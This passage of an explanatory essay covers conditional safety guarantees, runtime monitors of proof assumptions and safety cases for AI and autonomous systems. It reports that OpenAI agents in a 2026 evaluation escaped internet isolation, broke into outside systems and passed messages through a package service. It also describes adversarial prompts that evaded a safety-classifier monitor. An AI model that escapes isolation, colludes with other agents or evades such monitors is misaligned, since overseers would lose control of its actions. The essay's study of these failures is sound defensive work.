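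For that case, Ammann suggests limiting how much the system can communicate. If a verifier accepts an answer only with a proof that it is the sole correct one, the AI can either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of its own choosing. Another commenter reads this as a crude model of human psychology in which people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits. The commenter adds that nobody knows the number and that response times could leak more information. The idea is a sensible over-approximation, but it excludes most of what people use language models for, since few questions have a provably unique answer.

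The critics are right about where the difficulty lies, but moving it into a world model still has some value because a written model gives reviewers something specific to criticize, as the virus example shows. The two sides also agree on more than their titles suggest. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, and Ammann agrees with him that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about. Her guarantees would instead concern what the system's outputs do in the world model. They still disagree about whether anyone can write a world model that is both sound and useful for the domains where advanced AI is most dangerous, and nobody in the exchange has an example of one.

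### Where the two main programmes stand in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began under Dalrymple. Its goal in 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its organisers hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

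The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025, it cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann writes in the *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026 that the £18 million for that phase went to software tools for writing and checking formal models. She also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

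According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids, although the first round was to finish. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Their targets include the containment of AI agents and code on millions of Android devices.

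ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and not to any failure of world models, so they don't settle the dispute. But they move the programme's main demonstrations towards systems for which realizability is easiest to defend. People design software and hardware from written rules, and can inspect much of what a proof has to assume about them. As a precedent, Ammann's thesis cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

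The programme still pursues its wider ambition in its theoretical work. Its modelling language is meant to handle both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. The thesis also acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, and the programme funds tools to help people audit them. The programme ends in late 2027, so it has about a year left to show how much people can audit with these tools.

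LawZero, a nonprofit that builds on Yoshua Bengio's research, is developing what it calls Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* outlines a design in which a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator checks them, with neither part having goals of its own. LawZero reports that Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million. Its main theoretical publication of the year, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), sets out a draft safety case for such a predictor.

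Unlike the harm bound, that work mainly addresses the danger that a predictor might develop aims of its own. An honest predictor with no aims can still be wrong about a rare context that none of its theories describes. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that any proof of safety depends on the world, so Scientist AI needs a world model like every other design. According to the paper, Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks to build that model and to draw conclusions from it. A guardrail based on Scientist AI would then inherit the harm bound's assumptions that the networks approximate the posterior well enough and that the truth is among the theories they can represent.

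## Testing an assumption before use and monitoring it in operation

A list of theories, a plant model and a norm bound are all claims about the world, which observations can contradict but seldom confirm. For example, a plant model rules out some transitions, so a single reliable observation of one refutes the model. But even a million transitions that fit the model don't show that it is correct in states nobody has visited, which the proof also requires.

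Some assumptions can be false for a long time with no sign of it in the data. A driver who always brakes gently doesn't find out that the tyres are worn until the first full-force stop, which is likely to be in an emergency.

| Assumption | What would refute it | Why the evidence may come too late |
|---|---|---|
| Braking is at least b | A full-force stop that is too weak | Nobody brakes at full force until it matters |
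| Performance changes no faster than L | Two measurements with a steeper slope between them | The steepest part may lie among the untried, unsafe settings |
| The truth is among the guardrail's theories | Data that are improbable under all of them | A rare context hardly affects the totals |
| The sensor model is right | A reading that the model rules out | A wrong reading can look plausible |
| Calibration and new data are exchangeable | New scores that rank too high or too low too often | The first unusual case may be the critical one |
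| The specification includes every harm | A harm that somebody notices | The system records only what the specification measures |

No monitor inside the system can cover the last row of the table. The other rows are worth monitoring, as long as the developer knows how late the alarm may be.

### From an assumption to an alarm

Building a monitor takes five steps. The example here is the stop-sign car from earlier, whose proof assumes braking of at least 5 m/s².

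1. Restate the assumption as a condition on quantities the system can measure. During full braking, the car's speed should fall by at least 0.5 m/s every tenth of a second.
2. Choose a test. The monitor could compare each speed reading with the one at the start of braking.
3. Set the alarm threshold. If a reading can be off by 0.05 m/s, the difference between two readings can be off by 0.1 m/s, so the monitor should ignore shortfalls up to that size.
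4. Decide what the system does on alarm. The car might approach all later signs more slowly.
5. Measure the delay by making the assumption false on purpose, for example on a wet test track.

On a wet road with braking of 4 m/s², the shortfall grows by 0.1 m/s every tenth of a second. An alarm is certain despite the noise only once the shortfall exceeds 0.2 m/s, which takes 0.3 seconds at ten readings a second. Developers can also run this check on recorded drives before deployment, if the recordings include some hard braking.

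### Deriving the check from the proof

A hand-written check may not match the proof's assumptions. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) avoids this by deriving the check from the verified model. The model is a loop in which a controller picks an action and the system then follows its equations of motion for some time. The proof shows that every state the loop can reach is safe.

The monitor checks whether one pass through the loop could lead from each measured state to the next. ModelPlex expresses this check as an arithmetic formula and proves that the model allows every transition that satisfies the formula. If every transition passes, the real run is also a run of the model, so the safety theorem applies to it. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that can't measure their state exactly.

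*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) gives a small car model with two actions, accelerating at a rate A and coasting. If A is 2 m/s² and the car is going at 10 m/s, the model allows a speed of 10.2 or 10.0 m/s a tenth of a second later. A reading of 10.1 contradicts the model, and so does 9.95, which a slight headwind could cause. Neither reading is a sign of danger, because the verified property is only that the speed never becomes negative. To avoid these false alarms, the engineer has to include a range of disturbances in the model, which makes the proof harder.

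ModelPlex produces two kinds of monitor. A controller monitor checks a proposed action before it takes effect, so it can supervise an unverified neural network. A model monitor can check the physical system's behaviour only after it has occurred. The older Simplex design also monitors control decisions and has a backup controller like the one Ammann describes. As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains, ModelPlex adds a proof that the monitors are correct, and it checks the physics as well as the control decisions. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and tested the result on commodity robots. The remaining assumption is that the physical environment behaves as modelled, which the monitors check as the robot runs.

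### Keeping several models and discarding the refuted ones

A model monitor can show that a model is wrong, but it doesn't supply a better one. Fulton and Platzer's method therefore starts with several verified models and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. After each step, it discards the models that the observed transition contradicts.

In their cruise-control example, an unknown factor p scales the car's response to each command. Suppose the car is going at 20 m/s, the strongest braking command is 6 m/s², and the candidate values of p are 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The car then needs 33, 44 or 67 metres to stop, so at first it has to keep a gap of 67 metres. A gentle braking command of 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second lowers the speed by 0.20, 0.15 or 0.10 m/s, depending on p. If the speed falls by 0.15 m/s, only the model with p = 0.75 remains, and a gap of 44 metres is enough. The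 car can learn this safely only because, in every model, p is the same for gentle and hard braking, so the test would not detect brakes that fade under full force.

The theorem guarantees that every state is safe if the starting list contains an accurate model and there is always an action that is safe in all the remaining models. The first condition is the realizability assumption of the Bayesian guardrail, without the probabilities. It is easier to satisfy with a list than with a single model, and Fulton and Platzer provide tools that lengthen the list by changing a model together with its controller and proof. One tool adds a disturbance to the equations, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

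If the true p is 0.4, the speed falls by 0.08 m/s and all three models are ruled out. The published algorithm allows an action if it is safe in every remaining model. With no models left, every action meets that condition, so the algorithm stops restricting actions just when the data have shown that the realizability assumption is false. An implementation therefore has to raise an alarm when no models remain. Sensor noise is another risk, because one bad reading can permanently rule out the true model.

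In a simulated cruise-control task with 1,000 training episodes, the method had no crashes, while an earlier method that relied on one model had 204. The true model was on the method's list of models, so the result confirms the theorem but doesn't test its main assumption.

### Which perception errors a system can tolerate

For a camera-based system, the assumption that the network's estimates are exact is false, and monitoring it would produce constant alarms. Knowing which errors matter is more useful. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) computed which errors matter for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway. A 24-layer network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within eight metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

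The model includes the controller and the aircraft but not the camera or the network, and it allows the network's estimates to take any value. An algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states and rules out every estimate that could make reaching one unavoidable. The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption, which means that a network keeps the modelled aircraft safe exactly when it satisfies this assumption.

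Three positions and three headings give nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is too far right and pointing right, three of these are acceptable, because the controller responds to each by turning left. The industrial partner uses such conditions to set requirements for the network. The assumption is also a compact monitor, with seven states compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 positions, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

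The aircraft's true position isn't available during operation, so the monitor uses only the estimates. This works because the model is deterministic and the starting position is known, so the steering commands determine where the modelled aircraft is. The monitor's accuracy is therefore limited by the model, which is very coarse. In the model, an aircraft that is "straight" and doesn't steer stays in the same position, but "straight" includes headings up to about 11.7 degrees off. Suppose a real aircraft starts on the centre line with a heading of 10 degrees, and the network keeps estimating that it is centred and straight. The aircraft will be more than eight metres off the line after about 45 metres, and the monitor will never raise an alarm.

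Păsăreanu and colleagues also used the network's errors on 11,108 images to calculate the probability that the monitor would stop the system during a run. This probability approaches 1 as runs get longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. An operator therefore has to plan for these stops as part of normal operation.

### Combining several monitors

Most guarantees depend on several assumptions, each with its own monitor. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) combine the monitors' outputs into one estimate of the probability that all the assumptions hold. They first calibrate each monitor on data where the truth is known, so that assumptions given 80% confidence hold about 80% of the time. The simplest way to combine the confidences is to multiply them. If two assumptions are independent and each has a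 90% chance of holding, the chance that both hold is 81%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, so in this case poor calibration is a bigger worry than dependence.

The tests used two simulated systems with verified neural controllers: an underpowered car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. One monitor estimated whether the system's state (and, for the car, its sensor noise) was within the verified range, and the other estimated whether recent observations fitted the model. In the table, AUC is the probability that a monitor gives higher confidence to a random moment with a safe outcome than to one with an unsafe outcome, so guessing would score 0.5. Overconfidence is the largest amount by which the stated confidence exceeded the actual frequency of safe outcomes in any of ten confidence bands.

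| Monitor | Car: AUC | Car: overconfidence | Vehicle: AUC | Vehicle: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 46 points | 0.80 | 32 points |
| Model monitor alone | 0.67 | 44 points | 0.66 | 32 points |
| Product | 0.78 | 18 points | 0.82 | 18 points |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 47 points | 0.81 | 42 points |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | None | 0.83 | 14 points |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.76 | 57 points | 0.92 | 22 points |

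All the combinations predicted safety better than either monitor alone, but with 18 points of overconfidence, a stated 95% can really be 77%. Recalibrating more cautiously removed the product's overconfidence for the vehicle but left it almost unchanged for the car. The car's model monitor had become more cautious on average, but less so when it was over 90% confident, which is when an operator would rely on it most. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning and not for the final judgment of safety.

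The monitors also had an advantage that other systems may lack. When an assumption failed, the car was safe only 18% of the time and the vehicle only 6%, so a failed assumption was usually a sign of real danger. In the three-vehicle conformal test described earlier, by contrast, most misses were harmless, so a monitor for that assumption would mostly raise needless alarms.

A learned monitor also assumes that new data resemble its training data, so without adaptation it can fail for the same reason as the system it monitors. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict safety from camera images and warn that an evaluator trained in advance often loses its calibration when conditions change. They adapt the evaluator during operation without new labels.

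### Betting against exchangeability

No single observation can refute exchangeability, so a monitor has to accumulate evidence. A conformal test martingale does this by betting. The p-value of each new score is the share of scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by a betting function g(p) after each p-value p. The bet is fair when g averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, the condition given in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017).

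For the pedestrian forecasts, a simple bet multiplies the capital by 3 if p is at most 0.1 and by 7/9 otherwise. This is fair because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. Small p-values mean unusually large forecast errors, so the bet pays off if errors grow. Here is one possible run:

| Forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
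| Multiplier | 0.78 | 3 | 0.78 | 3 | 3 | 0.78 | 3 | 3 |
| Capital | 0.78 | 2.33 | 1.81 | 5.44 | 16.3 | 12.7 | 38.1 | 114 |

Ville's inequality, which also underlies the Bayesian harm bound, limits the probability that a bettor's capital in a fair game ever reaches c to at most 1/c. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitor runs. *WATCH* (2025), which adapts these tests to deployed AI systems, points out that a user can also read the capital as a running measure of evidence, without fixing a threshold.

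The run in the table is a lucky one. When icy pavements double the errors, p is at most 0.1 about 32% of the time. If the ice is there from the start and the record of earlier errors is long, the capital typically takes about 26 forecasts to reach 100. Detection takes longer if the ice arrives later, because the bettor tends to lose capital while the data are exchangeable. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) notes the same tendency in its own martingales. After 100 ordinary forecasts, the capital is typically around 0.00001, and a change at that point takes about 92 forecasts to detect instead of 26.

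The bet also misses small changes. If the share of forecasts with p at most 0.1 rises from 10% to 15%, the capital still tends to shrink, because the share must exceed about 19% for it to grow. A smaller bet, with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.944, would detect the rise after about 380 forecasts but would take twice as long to detect the ice. Practical methods combine several bets or adjust them as forecasts arrive.

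Before deployment, a developer can run the martingale on stored data in its original order and then on shuffled copies. Shuffling makes the data exchangeable, so frequent alarms on the shuffled copies suggest that the test is faulty. Capital that grows large only on the original order suggests drift.

According to *Betting on Moments* (2026), the p-values have to discard information, because under exchangeability any martingale based on the full data sequence stays constant and can't detect anything. As a result, tests based on these p-values can't detect a change that leaves the ranks of the scores uniform. Computing the scores in conformal prediction also requires the correct answer. A car can record where the pedestrian went two seconds later, but a system that answers medical questions may never receive the correct answers.

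### Delays and false alarms for safety classifiers

Safety classifiers, which flag harmful prompts to a language model, rarely receive correct labels in time. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, therefore monitored the classifiers' scores. The monitor raises an alarm when the distribution of the last 100 or 200 scores differs too much from a fixed reference. The 800 test runs covered four classifiers and five kinds of change. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks.

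Every run eventually produced an alarm. In 86.8% of them, the alarm came after the change and a matching run without a change produced no alarm. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one. It ranged from about 24 to 94 prompts, depending on the classifier and type of change. The changed prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so the test was easier than detecting a gradual loss of accuracy.

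False alarms occurred in 2.0% to 9.5% of the 500-prompt runs without a change, depending on the classifier. At a million prompts a day, those rates would produce roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily. On a realistic mixture of harmless traffic, including code and creative writing, the rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on that mixture lowered it to 2.6%. Setting the threshold therefore relies on another assumption about the data, that the calibration sample represents normal use.

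Slow or partial changes were much harder to detect. In a simulation where 12% of prompts came from the changed distribution, the monitor caught 55% of the cases, after an average of 1,421 prompts. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, caught all of them after an average of 88 prompts. But CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run on mixed harmless traffic and barely changed in another. Leong could not reconcile the two results.

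Leong also tried a martingale that avoids lost capital by keeping 50 bets with different starting times. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5%, each bet raises an alarm only after multiplying its stake by 1,000. In tests without a change, false alarms occurred in at most 1% of runs, although those tests reused the reference scores. But with 20% changed prompts from a simulated source, the martingale detected only 13% of cases for the classifier Llama Guard, while the simpler monitor detected 97%. Its false-alarm bound also covers only 50 prompts at a time, and even that depends on an unproved step, because the method compares every score with the same frozen reference.

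A monitor that tracks a classifier's scores can miss the inputs that fool the classifier. Leong streamed 22 harmful prompts that had been altered until the classifier DeBERTa scored them as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the scores looked like those of ordinary harmless prompts.

### When the alarm comes too late

A delay of 40 prompts may be tolerable if one missed prompt does little harm, but a car may not have time for a delay of even one step. The stop-sign car begins full braking ten metres before the sign at 10 m/s, which is exactly enough distance on a dry road. On the wet road, a perfect monitor would detect the weak braking after a tenth of a second. By then the car is 9.0 metres from the sign, moving at 9.6 m/s, and needs 11.5 metres to stop. It is already braking as hard as it can, so no fallback can keep it from passing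 the sign.

A monitor can warn earlier if it looks ahead. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) monitor a satellite as it approaches another one. A neural network, the barrier certificate, gives every state a number, and the satellite is safe if that number can never fall below zero. Checking this for every state takes too long for large networks, and a standard verifier failed to verify one network in over two hours. Their monitor checks the certificate only for states the satellite could reach next.

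For the network that the verifier couldn't finish analyzing, the monitor found violations in five of 323 runs when it looked four seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, and the satellite makes a decision every 100 milliseconds. But the theorem requires every check to finish in time, so a safety case should report the slowest check time rather than the average.

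Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fail-safe may react too late if the satellite is already close to the edge of the safe region. Their monitor also predicts future states with the system model, so it can catch a faulty certificate early, but its predictions are wrong if the model is wrong. If a look-ahead monitor for the stop-sign car had used a dry-road braking model, it would have raised no alarm as the car approached the sign.

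The fallback that takes over after an alarm also depends on assumptions. It needs to start from a state from which it can recover, and it often uses the same sensors and actuators as the system it replaces. If the racing car's laser scanner loses rays near a reflective surface, a backup controller that steers by the same scanner is no safer. The aircraft monitor aborts, and the model does not cover what happens next, although stopping may protect that aircraft while leaving it in the path of another.

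After an alarm, Leong's system switches to reweighted conformal prediction sets. For three of the four classifiers, nearly all the weights were the same, so the fallback recovered little or none of the lost coverage, and it gave no error message. Reducing the data to 32 dimensions before calculating the weights restored much of the lost coverage for two of those classifiers on one type of change. The alarm alone would not have revealed the problem with the fallback, so developers should test the fallback with the assumption already broken.

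Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that a vehicle has to detect a failed assumption and also work out what the failure means for safe operation. Poor visibility might require a lower speed, while a failed brake might require stopping at once by other means. A single alarm that covers every assumption can't distinguish these cases. Where possible, each alarm should trigger a response that doesn't depend on the failed assumption. A car that detects that its brakes are weaker than assumed can slow down well before the next sign, and a classifier whose scores have shifted can pass doubtful prompts to human reviewers, if there are enough reviewers to handle the false alarms.

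## Stating a conditional guarantee in a safety case

Developers set out their claims in a safety case, and an alarm is of little use unless people know which of those claims it contradicts. If the case gives only a theorem's conclusion, readers will mistake a conditional guarantee for an unconditional one. The case must therefore also list the theorem's assumptions, give a reason to believe each one, and name the events that would make the developer withdraw the claim.

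### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* defines the three basic parts of a safety case, which are claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular object, such as "this drone's test flights injure nobody". Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is a rule that leads from evidence or smaller claims to the claim. Many cases also have a context that specifies what the claims are about, such as which drone and which building. A defeater is a specific reason a claim might be false, which the developer either answers or records as open.

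In this scheme, a theorem works as an argument. "If A holds, then P(violation) ≤ δ" is a rule for inferring a bound on the risk from A, and each assumption in A is a subclaim that needs its own evidence. The same paper lists formal methods as one of seven families of evidence. This category fits the proof, because a checked proof is excellent evidence that the rule is valid. But a developer who cites the whole guarantee as evidence for "P(violation) ≤ δ" leaves A out of the safety case.

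One of the smaller claims should always be that the running code implements the algorithm in the theorem. A team that runs SafeOpt with β set to 2, for example, can't support that claim.

### Assumptions hidden in the context

A common mistake is to put an assumption in the context, where nobody has to defend it. Goal Structuring Notation, the usual diagram language for safety cases, makes this easy because it requires support for claims but not for context boxes. It also has a separate symbol for assumptions, which its standard defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". A developer can therefore write "Context: new forecast errors are exchangeable with the calibration errors" without breaking any rule, and a reviewer who checks only that every claim has evidence will find nothing missing.

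One way to catch the mistake is to ask whether the statement could be false even when everybody follows the procedures. The choice of building, the software version and the number of test flights are decisions, so they belong in the context. "The air in the hall is still" could be false because a ventilation fan has switched on, so it needs evidence. A developer can turn some assumptions into decisions by restricting how people use the system. For example, "the car drives only on dry roads" can go in the context if the car is designed not to drive in the rain, but the case then needs a new claim that the car can detect rain.

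A description of the setup can hide assumptions that need evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they could write files to an internal service that manages software packages, and they used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. A safety case for that evaluation could easily have listed "agents run in isolated environments" as context, because that is how engineers would describe the setup. Stating it as a claim would have required evidence about every service the agents could reach.

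The same mistake can occur when drawing the boundary of the whole system. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that complex systems often fail even though every component meets its requirements. They blame many of these failures on a boundary that includes the mechanism and its direct users but excludes the wider organisation and society.

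### Rewriting "provably safe with 99% probability"

Suppose a team uses SafeOpt to tune two settings of a drone's flight controller. The flights take place in a hall, with a net between the drone and the people. A pair of values for the settings counts as safe if the drone stays within half a metre of its planned path. The team plans 40 flights, sets δ to 1%, and writes in its safety case that "the controller is provably safe with 99% probability".

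This sentence is misleading even if every assumption holds. The 99% is the probability that all 40 flights use safe settings, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of flights that are safe. The theorem also applies only to the conditions of the test flights, and the same settings could perform quite differently on a windy delivery route. The word "safe" is too broad, because the theorem bounds only how far the drone strays from its path.

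Filling in a template forces the team to settle these points.

| Field | What to write | Entry for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Everything whose change could invalidate the proof or the evidence | Drone 4, its propellers and payload, flight software 2.3, tuning program 1.1, the flight hall |
| Property | The exact event whose probability the theorem limits | A flight uses settings that take the drone more than 0.5 m off its path |
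| Quantifiers | What the statement covers, and what is random | All flights in the run together, for this one drone; only the measurement noise is random |
| δ and time span | The probability and the period it applies to | 1% for the whole run of 40 flights |
| Assumptions | Each with its evidence, owner, consequence if false and monitor | See the next table |
| Withdrawal | The events that end the claim | The end of the run, a change to the system, or an alarm from a monitor |

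The entries lead to a longer but more accurate claim:

> For drone 4 in the listed configuration, if assumptions 1 to 6 hold, there is at most a 1% probability that at least one of the 40 tuning flights uses settings that take the drone more than 0.5 metres off its path. The team will withdraw this claim if the configuration changes or a monitor shows that an assumption is false.

The second table covers the assumptions. The figures are invented but realistic.

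| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | If it is false | Withdraw the claim if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The performance function has a norm of at most 2 | A simulated drone's function has a norm of 1.2 | Control engineer | The theorem gives no limit on unsafe flights | The fitted curve's norm exceeds 2, after an allowance for noise |
| 2. Performance changes no faster than L | The steepest slope in the simulation, plus 50% | Control engineer | SafeOpt may certify unsafe settings | Two flights show a steeper slope, after an allowance for noise |
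| 3. Repeated flights differ only through camera error, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm | 30 flights at the starting settings | Test engineer | A single flight can stray too far even at a safe setting | Repeated flights differ by more than camera error explains |
| 4. The starting settings are safe | The same 30 flights | Test engineer | The first flight may fail | A flight at these settings strays more than 0.5 m |
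| 5. The drone doesn't change during the run | A fresh battery for each flight, and propeller checks | Technician | Earlier flights no longer describe the drone | A repeat of the starting settings every tenth flight differs by more than 4 cm |
| 6. The program carries out the algorithm in the theorem, including its formula for β | Code review | Software engineer | The theorem is about a different program | Anyone changes the code |
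| 7. A drone within 0.5 m of its path harms nobody | The net is 1 m from the path | Safety officer | The theorem limits the wrong event | A near miss occurs within 0.5 m of the path |

Assumption 3 is easy to overlook. SafeOpt's theorem covers the underlying performance of each setting and treats all variation between flights as measurement noise. If gusts rather than camera errors cause the variation, a flight at a setting with an average deviation of 0.45 metres can still exceed 0.5 metres without violating the theorem's guarantee.

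Each assumption has a named owner, who must act when an alarm goes off and report how strong the evidence is. Here the control engineer would have to report that the evidence for assumption 1 is weak, because the simulation gives the norm of the simulated drone's function, and the real drone may vibrate at settings where the simulated one flies smoothly. The monitor for this assumption is also weak, because a norm estimated from flights usually approaches the true value from below.

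The team can't avoid this problem by testing the 1% figure directly. The claim is about whole runs, so a run of 40 safe flights counts as only one success. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs contain an unsafe setting would take 299 complete runs without one, or nearly 12,000 flights. The theorem is attractive because it can replace this testing, but it can do so only if there are other grounds for believing its assumptions.

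As an indented list, the argument looks like this:

- Claim 1: Tuning the drone injures nobody.
  - Argument: The drone can injure someone only if it strays from its path (assumption 7) and also gets through the net.
  - Claim 2: The probability that any of the 40 flights uses unsafe settings is at most 1%.
    - Argument: The SafeOpt theorem leads from assumptions 1 to 6 to this limit.
    - Evidence for the argument: the published proof.
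    - Claim 2.1: The norm is at most 2 (assumption 1).
      - Evidence: the simulation.
      - Defeater, open: The real drone may vibrate where the simulated one doesn't.
    - Claim 2.2: Performance changes no faster than L (assumption 2).
      - Evidence: the simulation.
      - Defeater, open: Vibration could also make the slope steeper.
    - Claim 2.3: Repeated flights differ only through camera error (assumption 3).
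      - Evidence: 30 repeated flights.
      - Defeater, answered: A ventilation fan could push the drone, so the technician disconnects it.
    - Claims 2.4 to 2.6: Assumptions 4 to 6 hold, on the evidence in the table.
  - Claim 3: The net stops the drone at any speed it can reach in the hall.
    - Evidence: load tests with a dummy drone at top speed.
    - Defeater, answered: Someone could walk inside the net, so opening the gate cuts the motors.

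With two open defeaters, the team hasn't established claim 2 and shouldn't quote the 1%. It can still start tuning, because claim 3 supports claim 1 without the theorem. SafeOpt will probably prevent some crashes, which is reason enough to use it. The team could also switch to LoSBO, which would remove assumption 1 but require a hard limit on the noise. Doctors who use SafeOpt to tune a deep brain stimulator have no equivalent of the net, so an open defeater against the norm bound would be a reason for them not to start.

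### How existing guidance treats assumptions

The net is an example of what Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard. They distinguish two ways of making a case for a system that contains AI. From the "trustworthiness" perspective, developers try to show that the AI component itself behaves well. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the "dependability" perspective, in which developers surround the AI with simpler systems that catch its errors, so that the case needs only weak assumptions about the AI. Real systems can fall anywhere between the two, depending on how much the case relies on the AI's own behaviour.

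Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards because critical systems typically need to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing can't establish such a rate by itself, so engineers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning today, and they call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. This objection is strong against a theorem about a large network's behaviour but much weaker against one about a simple guard, such as the braking rule for the car at the stop sign.

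But that car still needs a camera and a network to find the sign. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards can't perceive their surroundings without AI. Their suggestions include using several dissimilar systems and restricting perception to very narrow operating conditions, which they call micro-ODDs (an operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions a system is meant for). Narrow conditions make a claim about perception easier to support, but the case must also show that the system can tell when it has left them.

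Assurance 2.0, the same two researchers' method for writing safety cases, deals with assumptions more directly. Each step in the argument needs a side-claim explaining why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. When a step relies on a theorem, the side-claim would be that the theorem applies to this system and that its list of assumptions is complete. Developers also search for defeaters and record how they resolved each one. That search would have revealed the drone's vibration problem even if nobody had thought of it while filling in the tables.

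Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, want to measure the AI component's errors and include them in the argument. They propose analysing the whole system first and then its learned components, with statistical bounds on the components feeding into a bound for the system. The target for each component is

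P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where err is the component's error rate over the operational distribution, the mix of inputs it meets in use. They consider a guarantee of no failures infeasible because the environment is too uncertain. They also split a network's error into three parts. One of these, the approximation error, is the gap between the best network of the chosen type and the best possible classifier, so it measures how misspecified the class is.

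Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a neural network could reach the target alone, because it is so easy to find inputs that fool one, so they add a runtime monitor. The monitor groups past decisions by similarity and draws a box around each group. It accepts a new decision that falls in a box of good decisions and rejects one that falls in a box of bad ones. The recorded points in a box then give a bound on the error rate there. Hoeffding's inequality is one of the tools they suggest for this. With 1,000 independent points and no errors, for example, it limits the error rate to 3.9% at 95% confidence, while an exact calculation gives 0.3%. The developer should calculate the bound from points that were not used to draw the box, or the error rate will look too low.

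A second bound covers how often new inputs fall inside any box. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two bounds to future work, so their method is still a plan for a guarantee. Combining them may be hard because errors can accumulate across boxes. If there are 200 boxes and each box's bound has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 20%. The completed guarantee would still assume that the recorded points come from the operational distribution, which is the exchangeability problem again.

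A single error rate for a camera system is enough only if its failures are independent of other components' failures. If fog affects the camera and the laser scanner at the same time, the argument needs a bound on the error rate for the current input. A safety case that multiplies the failure rates of two components should list their independence as an assumption, with evidence and an owner like any other.

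Industry guidance puts more emphasis on what happens after deployment. AMLAS, the University of York's guidance for machine-learning components in autonomous systems, has six stages from scoping to deployment, with an argument pattern for each. AMLAS also calls for checks during operation that the key assumptions about the system and its environment still hold. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, centres on a safety case whose claims have safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means the claim may be false. The last column of the drone's second table serves the same purpose.

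### Safety cases for frontier AI

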